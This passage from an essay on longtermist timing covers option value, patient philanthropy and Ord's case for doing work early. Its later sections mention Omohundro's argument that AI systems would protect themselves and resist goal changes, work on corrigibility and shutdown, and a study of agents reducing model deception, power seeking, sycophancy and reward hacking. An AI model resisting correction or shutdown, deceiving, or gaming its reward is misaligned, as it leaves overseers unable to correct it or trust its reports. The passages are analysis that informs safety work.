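Shlegeris's *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020) quotes Ord's description of a typical wasteful mistake. Someone spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learns that another danger was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. She has lost some of the value of her time, but she has probably not made the world more dangerous. If the Foresight Institute was wrong to concentrate on nanotechnology, its mistake was mostly of this kind.

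Szilard's case is harder to classify. A commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post credits him with an effective campaign to get nuclear weapons to the democracies before totalitarian states had them, and adds that he did so with regret. If the campaign had made the difference, it would have helped create a danger that still threatens us, but it might also have prevented Hitler from being the only leader with a bomb. Szilard's effort was not wasted, whichever of these outcomes was worse.

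Pest control provides clearer examples of harm from factual ignorance, though the people involved were trying to save crops, not to shape the distant future. In 1935, scientists brought about a hundred toads from Hawaii to Queensland, bred them, and released the offspring to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. Australia now has perhaps 200 million toads, and nobody knows how to get rid of them. Because the toads multiplied, a very small act had an enormous effect and was very hard to undo.

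The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons made a harmful mistake, but their successors discovered it in time to largely reverse the harm. The chemicals were introduced as refrigerants around 1930 because they were much less poisonous than the gases then in use and didn't burn. In 1974, two chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

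### Mistakes that successors can correct

The calculation changes considerably if successors can correct the early actor's choice. Suppose again that mistakes are as harmful as successes are good, and that the early actor is right 60 percent of the time. But now successors review her choice and judge it correctly 80 percent of the time, keeping what they think is right and undoing the rest.

The probability that she chooses correctly and her choice survives is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The probability that she chooses wrongly and her choice survives is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. Her expected value is therefore 0.40 per unit of leverage, twice what it would be if nobody could change her decision. She needs only 1.5 times her successors' leverage to justify acting first, instead of three times. Acting first would have positive expected value even if she were right only half the time, because her successors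 would undo more of her mistakes than of her successes.

Someone confident in her judgement may prefer to make her choice permanent, so that nobody can undo it by mistake. In this example, a permanent choice is worth 2*p* − 1 and a reviewable one *p* − 0.2, so permanence is better only if *p* is above 0.8. She should therefore bind her successors only if she is a better judge than they will be, and the objection from ignorance gives her reason to doubt that she is.

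These figures make correction look easier than it often is. They are based on the assumptions that a choice can be undone without difficulty, that it does little harm before the review, and that the reviewers form their own opinions. The first assumption is false for the toads, since Australians have known for decades that the release was a mistake but haven't been able to reverse it. The last is false if the early actor's choice shapes what her successors believe.

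### What would show that an early actor is better than chance?

Feeling that a moment is decisive is poor evidence that it is. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who advised the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Li Si was partly right, since later dynasties kept the ideal of a single empire, but he could not have known from his sense of urgency which parts of his work would last.

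MacAskill uses the quotation to illustrate salience bias, the tendency to overrate events happening around us. He also suspects himself of confirmation bias. He would like the world to do more to prevent extinction, so he may be too quick to accept arguments that the danger is high. He thinks we have no good record of judging the long-run importance of events and have sometimes been badly wrong.

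A direct test would take a long time. Someone who guesses between two equally likely answers has about a 38 percent chance of getting at least 6 out of 10 right, but only about a 3 percent chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 right. We would therefore learn almost nothing from ten decisions, and nobody lives to see the results of a hundred independent decisions about the distant future. Forecasts about the next few years are easier to check, but a person can predict next year's technology very well without knowing how it will affect governments in three centuries. It is also unclear whether anyone can judge an act's total effects over such a period.

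An early actor can still test particular parts of a plan. In the 1920s, prickly pear cactus covered more than 20 million hectares of Australia. Before releasing a South American moth to control the cactus, scientists tested whether the moth's caterpillars would eat useful plants. They released the moth in 1926, and within about seven years it had destroyed most of the cactus. The sponsors of the toads, which were released nine years after the moth, therefore had a good example of how to look for harm in advance. But the tests covered only the places and plants the scientists had in mind. People later took the moth to the Caribbean, and from there it reached Florida and began to attack native cacti.

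Some long-term work passes much stricter tests. According to MacAskill, astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95 percent of those more than 1 kilometre across. They can predict where an asteroid will be next month, check whether they were right, and use the same physics to predict where it will be decades from now. If a survey finds nothing dangerous, it has wasted some money and telescope time. An early actor can rely on Shulman's argument in cases like this, because she has good evidence that her judgement is much better than chance and her likely mistakes would do little harm.

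Deflecting asteroids is less straightforward. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Someone who builds that technology early needs to understand orbits, but she also needs to judge who will control it in a hundred years, which astronomical observations can't help her do.

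## When is waiting to learn worth its cost?

An early actor who can't tell whether a project will help or do harm can wait until she, or somebody else, knows more. Whether she should wait depends on what she expects to learn and what will be lost by waiting.

Economists measure the expected benefit of learning as the value of information. This is the expected value of the best decision with a piece of evidence, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. Evidence that couldn't change the decision has no value by this measure.

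MacAskill's case for passing resources to better-informed people uses the same calculation. In his example, a successor has an 80 percent chance of choosing well instead of 60, so the better information is worth 0.2. Economists usually apply the method to one person who decides over time, but he extends it to a series of people. He suggests that we think of future people as machines for turning resources into good outcomes, though he admits that this sounds cold-hearted. The outcomes have to be good by our own standards, so a donor still needs successors who share her aims.

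### What the chance to wait is worth

In the 1970s, economists applied this idea to irreversible decisions. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners could spare the forests and still build the road later, but they couldn't restore the forests if they built the road and then learned how valuable the forests had been. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

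*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) reached a similar result and called the missing quantity quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when you expect to learn more before making it. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply used the averages.

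A two-period example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an irreversible act pays 10 if a theory is true and −8 if it is false, and that the two are equally likely. Acting now is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.

This is better than doing nothing, so a conventional analysis would favour acting. But suppose that waiting one period reveals whether the theory is true and reduces the payoff from 10 to 9. An actor who waits will then act only if the theory is true, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 9, or 4.5.

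This gain has two parts. If she waited but learned nothing, acting later would be worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 8, or 0.5. Delay therefore lowers the value of acting by 0.5, and the information adds 4. Fisher defines quasi-option value as the 4 added by the information. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the net gain of 3.5 over the best choice she could make today. Under either definition, she gains nothing by waiting unless the evidence arrives and she is still free to use it.

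The chance to act may also disappear while she waits. If this happens with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4.5(1 − *q*), which falls below 1, the value of acting now, once *q* is above about 78 percent. So she should wait even if she will probably lose the opportunity, because the large possible gain and large possible loss from acting now almost cancel out.

The result depends heavily on how much she will learn. Successors who know more than we do may still be unable to tell whether a particular theory is true. Suppose the evidence points the right way only some of the time, whether the theory is true or false, and she acts only when it favours the theory.

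| Chance that the evidence points the right way | Value of waiting | Chance of losing the opportunity at which acting now is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.50 | 78% |
| 90% | 3.65 | 73% |
| 80% | 2.80 | 64% |
| 70% | 1.95 | 49% |
| 60% | 1.10 | 9% |

If the evidence is right less than about 59 percent of the time, she should act now even if the opportunity is certain to last. The objection from ignorance therefore succeeds only if later people will learn enough about the question she faces, and learn it soon enough. With perfect evidence, she could wait up to about 150 years for an answer if the annual chance of losing the opportunity is 1 percent, 29 years if it is 5 percent, and 14 years if it is 10 percent.

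She may also be able to act now and undo the act if she learns that the theory is false. If this reduces the loss from a mistake from 8 to 2, acting now is worth 4, nearly as much as waiting. Acting now is better if the loss is less than 1. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for an unamendable constitution than for a law that expires in ten years.

Few people have measured quasi-option value outside finance. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary problems of valuing the forests mattered considerably more. We have no such estimate for the far future. The OECD adds that delay gains us nothing if nobody can resolve our ignorance. So anyone who thinks the long-run effects of our acts will always be unknowable can't use quasi-option value as a reason to wait.

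### When doing nothing is also irreversible

In the forest example, only the road is irreversible. Many long-term dangers are different, because something permanent may happen while everyone is waiting.

Suppose that the theory in the example is that a danger exists, and that some of the damage becomes permanent during the delay. A successful act might then produce a benefit of only 1 after the delay, so waiting would be worth 0.5, and the actor should act now. The two choices are equally good when the delayed act produces a benefit of 2, so waiting is worse only if the delay destroys more than 80 percent of the act's benefit. A loss that large isn't hard to imagine if the danger could cause extinction before anyone acts.

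Economists have debated whether to wait mostly in the context of climate change. One side said that the science was advancing quickly, so governments should postpone expensive emissions cuts until they knew how much harm warming would do. They added that the money lost by closing a power station too early can't be recovered. The other side replied that the damage from warming is also hard to reverse, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

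Expecting to learn more about a danger isn't always a reason to be more careful in the meantime. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows this by comparing two hypothetical societies that consume something that may turn out to be toxic. What people consume today adds to the damage they may suffer later. Both societies face the same risk, but only one expects research to reveal more about it. That society shouldn't always consume less today than the other.

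The prospect of learning more has two opposing effects on how much people sacrifice now. Research will let people adjust their later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now. Gollier and colleagues associate this effect with a strategy of "learn then act". But responding to the news also makes people's future consumption more variable, since they will consume a lot after good news and very little after bad. Cautious people prepare for this by making sacrifices early, which favours "act then learn".

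Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. If *v* is the value that people get from consumption, economists measure risk aversion as *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence, the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain, as *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. In the cases that Gollier and colleagues could solve, the prospect of better information increases precaution today only if *P* > 2*A*. For a common family of value functions, *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption and γ measures how strongly people dislike proportional risks. The condition then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

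Nobody knows whether people meet this condition. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. In their simulation with γ at 0.5, the best level of consumption today is 10 units with no information and 4 with the most informative research. If people also can't remove the toxic stock later, the best level falls below 2. With γ at 2, the prospect of research raises the best level if people can remove the stock later, and can raise or lower it if they can't.

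The economist Larry Epstein had published a more general test in 1980. Better evidence spreads out the beliefs people may hold after seeing it, without changing the average of those beliefs. Epstein considered how the future gain or loss from choosing slightly more of something now depends on those later beliefs. If the relationship is concave, so its graph bends downwards, a wider spread of beliefs lowers the average gain, and we should choose less now. If it is convex, we should choose more.

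Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so we can't use his test to decide whether to cut emissions more because we expect to learn. They derived another condition under which we should. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, were more optimistic about the original idea. They argued that the condition Gollier and colleagues found is enough to justify keeping options open but isn't required, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance.

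In many cases, the prospect of learning favours choices that keep more options open, which is a narrower conclusion than either side in the climate debate wanted. To apply it, we first have to know which choices those are. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's observation that investment in pollution control is itself hard to reverse. When both action and inaction close off options, we have to compare how much each closes off.

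The speed of learning also matters. In 1979, a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4 degrees only in 2021. Scientists learned a great deal in the meantime, including that people were definitely causing the warming. But a government that held off acting until it had a more precise estimate of the warming would have waited four decades, while annual emissions nearly doubled.

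### When a technology is easiest to control

David Collingridge described a similar problem for technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is the objection from ignorance applied to a single technology, where people lose leverage as they learn more.

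Leaded petrol is a good example. American companies began selling it in 1923. After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning, some doctors warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but they couldn't prove it. Banning the additive then would have been fairly cheap. By the 1970s, researchers had much better evidence that small amounts of lead harm children, but there were now hundreds of millions of cars, many with engines built for leaded fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

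The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were easier to phase out because companies could develop substitutes. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended choosing technologies that people can monitor, correct and abandon cheaply. This approach lets people act early without having to predict the future correctly, and it fits well with quasi-option value.

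The dilemma also describes only the two ends of a process, and the best time to act may be somewhere between them. Suppose regulators have 100 units of leverage over a new technology at first, 60 after ten years, 20 after twenty and 5 after thirty. Their chance of choosing the right rule rises from 55 percent to 65, 80 and then 95 percent over the same period, and a wrong rule does as much harm as a right one does good. The expected value of acting is then 10 at the start, 18 after ten years, 12 after twenty and 4.5 after thirty. Acting after ten years is the best of these options, while waiting thirty years for near certainty is worse than acting at once.

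The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a trade-off of this kind to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligent AI gave them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent. He then assumes that safety research reduces this risk over time. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a hundredth each year, he would launch at once because waiting gains too little. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and 1.7 years if it falls by nine-tenths. But Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves later generations for another paper. A longtermist can't simply adopt his delays, because she thinks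 that waiting a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the future that a catastrophe could destroy entirely.

### Saving for better-informed successors

A donor who waits usually saves her money to give later. MacAskill observes that if civilisation might last billions of years, a delay of a few centuries loses only a tiny proportion of the value she hopes to influence. Two centuries, for example, is one five-millionth of a billion years. But her loss is this small only if she can still influence the remaining value when she gives.

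The economist Philip Trammell has developed the most detailed models of patient giving. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, asks how much a donor should spend now and how much she should invest. As MacAskill describes the basic model, the expected good that she does at a given time depends on three things:

- how much money she spends at that time
- how quickly the returns to spending diminish
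- how good the available opportunities are, which is MacAskill's influentialness

We can write the good done as *h* × *u*(*x*), where *x* is the amount spent, *u* describes how returns diminish and *h* is the quality of the opportunities. Saving increases *x*, while learning tends to increase *h*. But *h* may fall, for instance if other donors take the best opportunities first.

The growth in *x* can be enormous. In MacAskill's example, a fund growing at 5 percent a year becomes 17,000 times larger in 200 years. The gain is smaller if doing good is like funding research, where each extra pound achieves less than the last. If the good done rises with the square root of spending, 17,000 times the money does about 130 times as much good.

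The world will also have grown richer. MacAskill calculates that if the fund's return exceeds the world economy's growth rate by one percentage point, its share of the economy rises only about sevenfold in 200 years. This smaller figure is more accurate for a donor who wants political influence, since she will be competing with people who have also grown rich. The larger figure applies if she wants to buy something whose price doesn't rise with everyone else's income.

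Both figures assume that the fund survives and that its trustees stay faithful to its purpose. In 1547, the English Crown confiscated the endowments that people had left to fund masses for their souls. Rulers had come to think the masses useless, so the donors lost their money partly through expropriation and partly through a change in values. Investors in Russian companies lost everything after the 1917 revolution. The money for Galton's professorship survived, but the professorship's purpose changed.

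Even a small annual risk of losing everything makes a large difference over two centuries. A fund that faces a 2 percent risk each year has about a 1.8 percent chance of lasting 200 years. Its expected value is still about 300 times the original sum, because the few funds that survive grow so large, but its expected share of the world economy falls to about an eighth of its starting level. When returns are only one percentage point above economic growth, any annual risk above about 1 percent shrinks the expected share.

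A one-in-a-thousand annual risk of extinction would reduce the fund's expected value by only about 18 percent over 200 years, much less than the 2 percent annual risk of expropriation or drift would. But if humanity dies out, the donor also loses the future she was saving to improve, and she might have spent the money on preventing extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* raises the happier possibility that later people will be so rich, or will have solved so many problems, that the gift is no longer much use.

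Benjamin Franklin's bequest is the best-known real case. According to the *Investing to give report* (2020) by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for 200 years, and by 1990 the funds had grown to $5 million and $2.3 million. If £1,000 was worth about $4,400 when Franklin died, the funds grew by roughly 3 to 3.5 percent a year before inflation. Their returns were higher than this, because both cities spent part of the money after the first century, as the will allowed. The bequest shows that a fund can last two centuries, but we remember it because it lasted, and people rarely discuss the funds that disappeared.

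Other donors' plans also affect the best time to give. Trammell's (2021) *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* studies donors who support the same public good but care about the future to different degrees. In the simplest cases, the more patient donors spend nothing early on, and the less patient ones spend nothing later. Patient donors can therefore have a reason to wait even if they would learn nothing by waiting. But if longtermists save while others spend, the people who care least about the distant future could make most of the early decisions, including any that later people can't reverse.

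Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that the people a donor wants to help could invest the money themselves. If the donor gives $10 billion to poor people now and they invest it at 7 percent a year, they or their heirs will have about $8.7 trillion in a century. That is the same amount they would have had if the donor had invested it for them, and they could have spent some of it earlier if they needed to. This is a good argument against delaying cash gifts, unless the recipients would save less than the donor thinks best. It is much weaker against saving in order to learn, because giving people cash doesn't help them or the donor learn how to prevent a disaster in 2200.

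### How two spending models treat learning

Founders Pledge tried to estimate the gain from a much shorter wait. Its researchers imagined a donor with $1 million who wants to do as much long-term good as possible and can either give now or invest for ten years. They multiplied three factors:

impact of waiting ÷ impact of giving now = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness.

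Persistence is how much of the money still goes to excellent projects after ten years. The researchers based most of their estimates on past data and expert surveys. They concluded that waiting had a 70 percent chance of doing more good than not waiting, and would do nine times as much good on average. Their 90 percent interval for this ratio ran from 0.1 to almost 40.

The 70 percent and the ninefold average have different causes. Waiting usually came out ahead because of investment returns, since a typical stock market fund had roughly doubled over a decade, before adjusting for inflation. The high average comes mainly from exogenous learning, meaning learning that happens whether or not the donor spends her money. Many experts thought there was a meaningful chance that a decade of learning would make the best opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective. Not all agreed, and the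 researchers thought it somewhat plausible that new donors would use up good opportunities faster than anyone discovered better ones.

The same method gave smaller gains for causes that people already understood better. For helping people alive today, waiting had a 50 percent chance of doing more good, with an average ratio of 2.1. For reducing animal suffering, the figures were 60 percent and 4.2. Economists have studied poverty for a long time, so the researchers expected donors to learn less about it in another decade. This supports one part of the objection from ignorance, that the less we know about a subject, the more we may gain by waiting, as long as somebody is learning about it.

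The ninefold figure is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks, because an average of ratios can mislead. Suppose waiting is equally likely to do ten times as much good as giving now or a tenth as much. The average ratio of waiting to giving now is 5.05, but so is the average ratio of giving now to waiting, so each choice seems about five times as good as the other. To compare them properly, we need to know how much good giving now would do in each case. Founders Pledge set this at 1 in every case, which leaves out the possibility that waiting does worst when giving now would have done the most good. A donor who believes an urgent danger may be close should worry about this possibility.

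Persistence had the least influence on the result. The researchers thought that a well-designed fund could prevent most losses, for example by having a legal duty to give its money to charity. That is reasonable over ten years, but similar rules did not protect the endowments that the Crown took in 1547. The researchers also excluded gifts that work like investments, such as persuading other donors to save, although they thought these might do as well as saving. They warned that their advice became less reliable for budgets above $100 million, because spending on that scale changes which opportunities remain for everyone else.

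A donor who saves can "watch then pounce", holding the money until an unusually good opportunity appears. This could make saving worthwhile even if opportunities get worse on average. But she has to recognise the opportunity when it comes, and MacAskill's examples suggest that most people at influential times did not recognise theirs.

Founders Pledge last updated the report in 2020 and says its overall views haven't changed. After the report, it launched a fund of this kind with $1 million from its first supporters, as its *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes. Someone who saved in 2020 has had a chance to learn a lot since then. But in those years MacAskill learned that human-level AI might come much sooner than he had assumed, which is a reason to stop waiting.

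80,000 Hours reports that all supporters of patience want to spend something on today's most pressing problems, usually AI safety and other work to prevent extinction. One reason is that working on real problems helps build an effective movement, so some spending now is also an investment.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer found less reason to wait when they modelled, in 2022, how quickly donors should spend money meant for AI safety. They estimated that these donors were collectively spending at most about 3 percent of their capital each year, and should spend at least 5 percent and in some cases as much as 35 percent. The donors in their model have reason to spend sooner because money left over when advanced AI arrives may come too late to help.

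The Founders Pledge calculation and Cook and Corlouer's model also treat learning differently. In the first, knowledge improves while the donor's money sits in the stock market. In the second, spending pays for research and influence, which build up over time. Returns diminish when donors spend too much at once, so they can't save everything until the last few years and then buy what they need. The difference matters in cases like solar panels, whose price fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. People who had waited could cut emissions far more cheaply, but the price fell largely because governments and companies had already bought panels when they were expensive.

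## Does research done early reduce the ignorance?

People who wait often have knowledge about long-term dangers only because others didn't wait, as with cheap solar panels. The objection from ignorance assumes that our successors will know more than we do, but it doesn't specify who will do the research needed to gain that knowledge.

Some knowledge, which we can call passive, arrives with time whatever the actor does. In 1990, nobody could be sure whether advanced AI would come from hand-written rules or from trained neural networks, but someone who cared only about its dangers could wait for computer scientists to find out. Other knowledge, which we can call produced, exists only if somebody does the work. For many questions about rare disasters, few people have any reason to do that work unless they care about the long-term future.

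If the knowledge has to be produced, waiting can't be good advice for everyone. Suppose, as in MacAskill's example, that people today have a 60 percent chance of choosing the right response to a danger, and their successors will have an 80 percent chance. Suppose also that the improvement comes entirely from research by ten groups, each of which adds two percentage points. If one group saves its money instead, the successors' chance falls only to 78 percent, so that group may still have good reason to wait. If all ten save, the successors' chance is 60 percent, and there is no reason to defer to them. The comparative version of the objection can therefore be good advice for one group only if enough others ignore it.

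Some evidence can only be collected early. In 1958, the American chemist Charles Keeling began measuring the carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Later scientists could not have taken those measurements, although air trapped in ice gives a rougher record of the same years.

Early researchers can also prepare their successors to learn from evidence that isn't available yet. In 1716, the astronomer Edmond Halley explained how observers around the world could calculate the distance to the Sun by timing Venus as it crossed the Sun's face. The next crossings would come in 1761 and 1769, and Halley, who was about 60, knew he wouldn't live to see them. His successors knew what to look for and sent expeditions to observe both crossings. Their best results were close to the modern figure.

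Early research can reduce ignorance, but this depends heavily on the kind of research. Halley knew exactly what he didn't know, but if a philanthropist had hired scholars in 1700 to study humanity's future, they would not have known which question to ask.

### Ord on the timing of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on existential risks depends on when somebody does it. Existential risks are risks of extinction or of some other permanent disaster for humanity.

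The main reason Ord gives for working later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how to deal with it. Someone who starts too soon, like the AI researcher in Ord's example, may choose the wrong danger, do what others would have done anyway, or do work that later tools would have made easy. Ord says we could blame the researcher for leaving so much to luck, though not for failing to be omniscient.

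Four other effects favour working early:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether a movement is going in the wrong direction and changing it. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs people who can work on any of them, it wastes less by noticing this sooner.
- **Self-improvement** is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A person who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. An organisation can improve itself by becoming less likely to collapse.
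- **Growth** increases the amount of labour available later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred later hours.
- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that people must complete one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research may be like this. Ord is least certain about this effect, since the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

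His figure for growth is optimistic. For one hour to become a hundred in 25 years, the movement would have to grow by about 20 percent every year. If it grew at that rate for only ten years, the hour would become about six. Ord expects growth to level off once a movement has recruited the people easiest to reach. He also warns that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

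Ord then gives two rough estimates. Because of nearsightedness, specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Labour that produces growth or sets a better course could be worth ten times as much now as later. If we measure both against specific research done later, an hour spent on growth today is worth more than a hundred hours of specific research today. He calls both estimates "quite plausible" but offers no data for them, so they mainly show how much he thought timing could matter.

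Ord allows some exceptions. Early research on a specific danger might show whether the danger is credible, win the respect of academics, or keep a movement's supporters interested when everything else is abstract. He says the research is valuable in these cases because it helps with course setting, self-improvement or growth. This is reasonable, but it makes his advice harder to test, because a researcher can say that almost any early project helps with one of those three things.

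Ord's own advice was subject to nearsightedness, and the dates in his essay are now mainly of historical interest. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. By 2025, MacAskill took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years. If it arrives in 2030, Ord's readers will have had only 16 years to prepare. In that case, at 20 percent a year, an hour of movement building in 2014 would have grown to about 18 hours, not a hundred, and specific research done then would have been less premature than he thought.

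In 2026, a moderator of the forum that hosts the Global Priorities Project version of the essay asked readers whether the movement should have spent the decade building up money, power and general expertise. One reader thought the movement had succeeded in many ways but still had too little talent and power for the biggest problems, partly because people had several times diverted resources from projects that were helping it grow. Another said that people who expect advanced AI soon had more influence on the discussion than their arguments deserved. The first comment is what we would expect if Ord was right about growth, but a few comments can't settle the question.

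### Preparing for a particular event

Shlegeris thought Ord's argument gave people a strong reason to build a field of AI safety researchers, who could do much of their best work in the last years before very capable AI. He distinguished this from saving for no known purpose, perhaps for billions of years. Someone building the field has a particular event in mind, a rough date and some idea of the skills people will need. She can check every few years whether the event still looks likely and whether the people she has trained are any good. Someone saving for an unknown purpose can't make these checks, and depends much more on distant successors sharing her aims.

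Cotton-Barratt objected to the related assumption that patient longtermists should save their money and urgent ones should spend it. Most longtermist giving funds research, training, books and community building. He regards this as investment, because it should eventually produce more money and more people who share the donor's aims. In his view, longtermism's resources had grown much faster than the stock market over the previous twenty years. So a donor should ask whether the best projects available now are still good investments, and resolving the dispute over patience wouldn't answer that question.

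Whether a longtermist is urgent or patient affects which projects she should choose. An urgent longtermist has more reason to fund work on a danger expected within decades, such as an engineered plague. A patient one can choose projects that take longer to produce benefits. Cotton-Barratt imagines an investment that returns 100,000 times its cost after a century, or about 12 percent a year. He suggests that better voting systems, better education and less corruption might have slow but large returns. An urgent longtermist might reject them because she would need the resources sooner. He guesses that both kinds of donor should give more now, but he is slightly more sympathetic to saving by urgent donors.

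His argument has a weakness, which he accepted when a reader raised it. A project's returns are fully useful to the donor only if the people who receive them use them as well as she would have. If she pays for better schools, the pupils will mostly spend their lives on things other than her goals. Savings have a similar problem, as the history of endowments shows, but trustees start with the donor's instructions.

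### AI safety research before deep learning

People wrote about the dangers of advanced AI for years before deep learning came to dominate the field after 2012. Their work is a good test of whether early research reduces ignorance, because they didn't know what kind of AI would succeed.

Specific designs went out of date fastest. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long account of how programmers might design a machine's system of goals. By 2004 he had replaced its account of what those goals should be, and he joked that the new version should last until late June. Both works describe programmers deliberately building goals into a machine, whereas today's developers train large networks on enormous amounts of data and then try to find out what the networks have learned.

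General arguments lasted better. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, because doing so helps with almost any goal. His argument didn't depend on how the machines were built, so deep learning didn't make it obsolete. Researchers now test AI models for power seeking.

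MIRI's mathematical work had mixed results. Its researchers hoped to understand how an ideal reasoner would think and decide, whatever it was made of. In 2016, they published a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The method is admired as mathematics but is far too slow to use in practice, and it has done little to make language models safer. A 2015 paper on how to build a machine that would let people correct it or switch it off had a more lasting influence, although it didn't solve the problem. It called this property corrigibility and showed why several simple proposals fail. Researchers still use the term and work on the problem.

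Learning from human judgements, one of the most useful early ideas, came from people who weren't trying to prevent a distant catastrophe. In 2008, Brad Knox and Peter Stone taught a program to play Tetris by having a person signal approval or disapproval. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind adapted the approach to deep networks in 2017, and companies later used it to train chatbots to follow instructions. This fits Ord's warning that some of the work might get done anyway through ordinary research.

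People disagree about how much of the early thinking was right. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models understand human values quite well, and that MIRI's writers had expected this to be much harder to achieve. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a clever machine to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders did not think that more than twenty years of work had reduced the ignorance nearly enough.

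The early writers may have had their largest effect through the people they recruited. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up advanced AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the technology, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but if he was even partly right, the growth that Ord recommended increased the danger as well as the number of people working on it. Building a movement can therefore multiply the harm a person does tenfold, as well as the good.

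### Will AI make present research redundant?

Another reason to wait is that AI may soon do the research itself. If AI will be able to do a year's work in an afternoon, a person may gain very little by doing that work today.

*Automated Alignment Researchers*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) looked for ways to train a model without correct answers to learn from. Anthropic scored their methods from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that the model did as well as one trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

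Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems. The ten problems were ways in which models misbehave, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the score to choose what to do next. The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The improvements carried over to a test that the agents hadn't seen and to larger models.

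Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts on each problem, so luck probably raised it.

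These results suggest that people should leave some research to machines. A donor in 2026 who wants to reduce a failure that researchers can already measure has little reason to pay someone to spend years trying one method after another.

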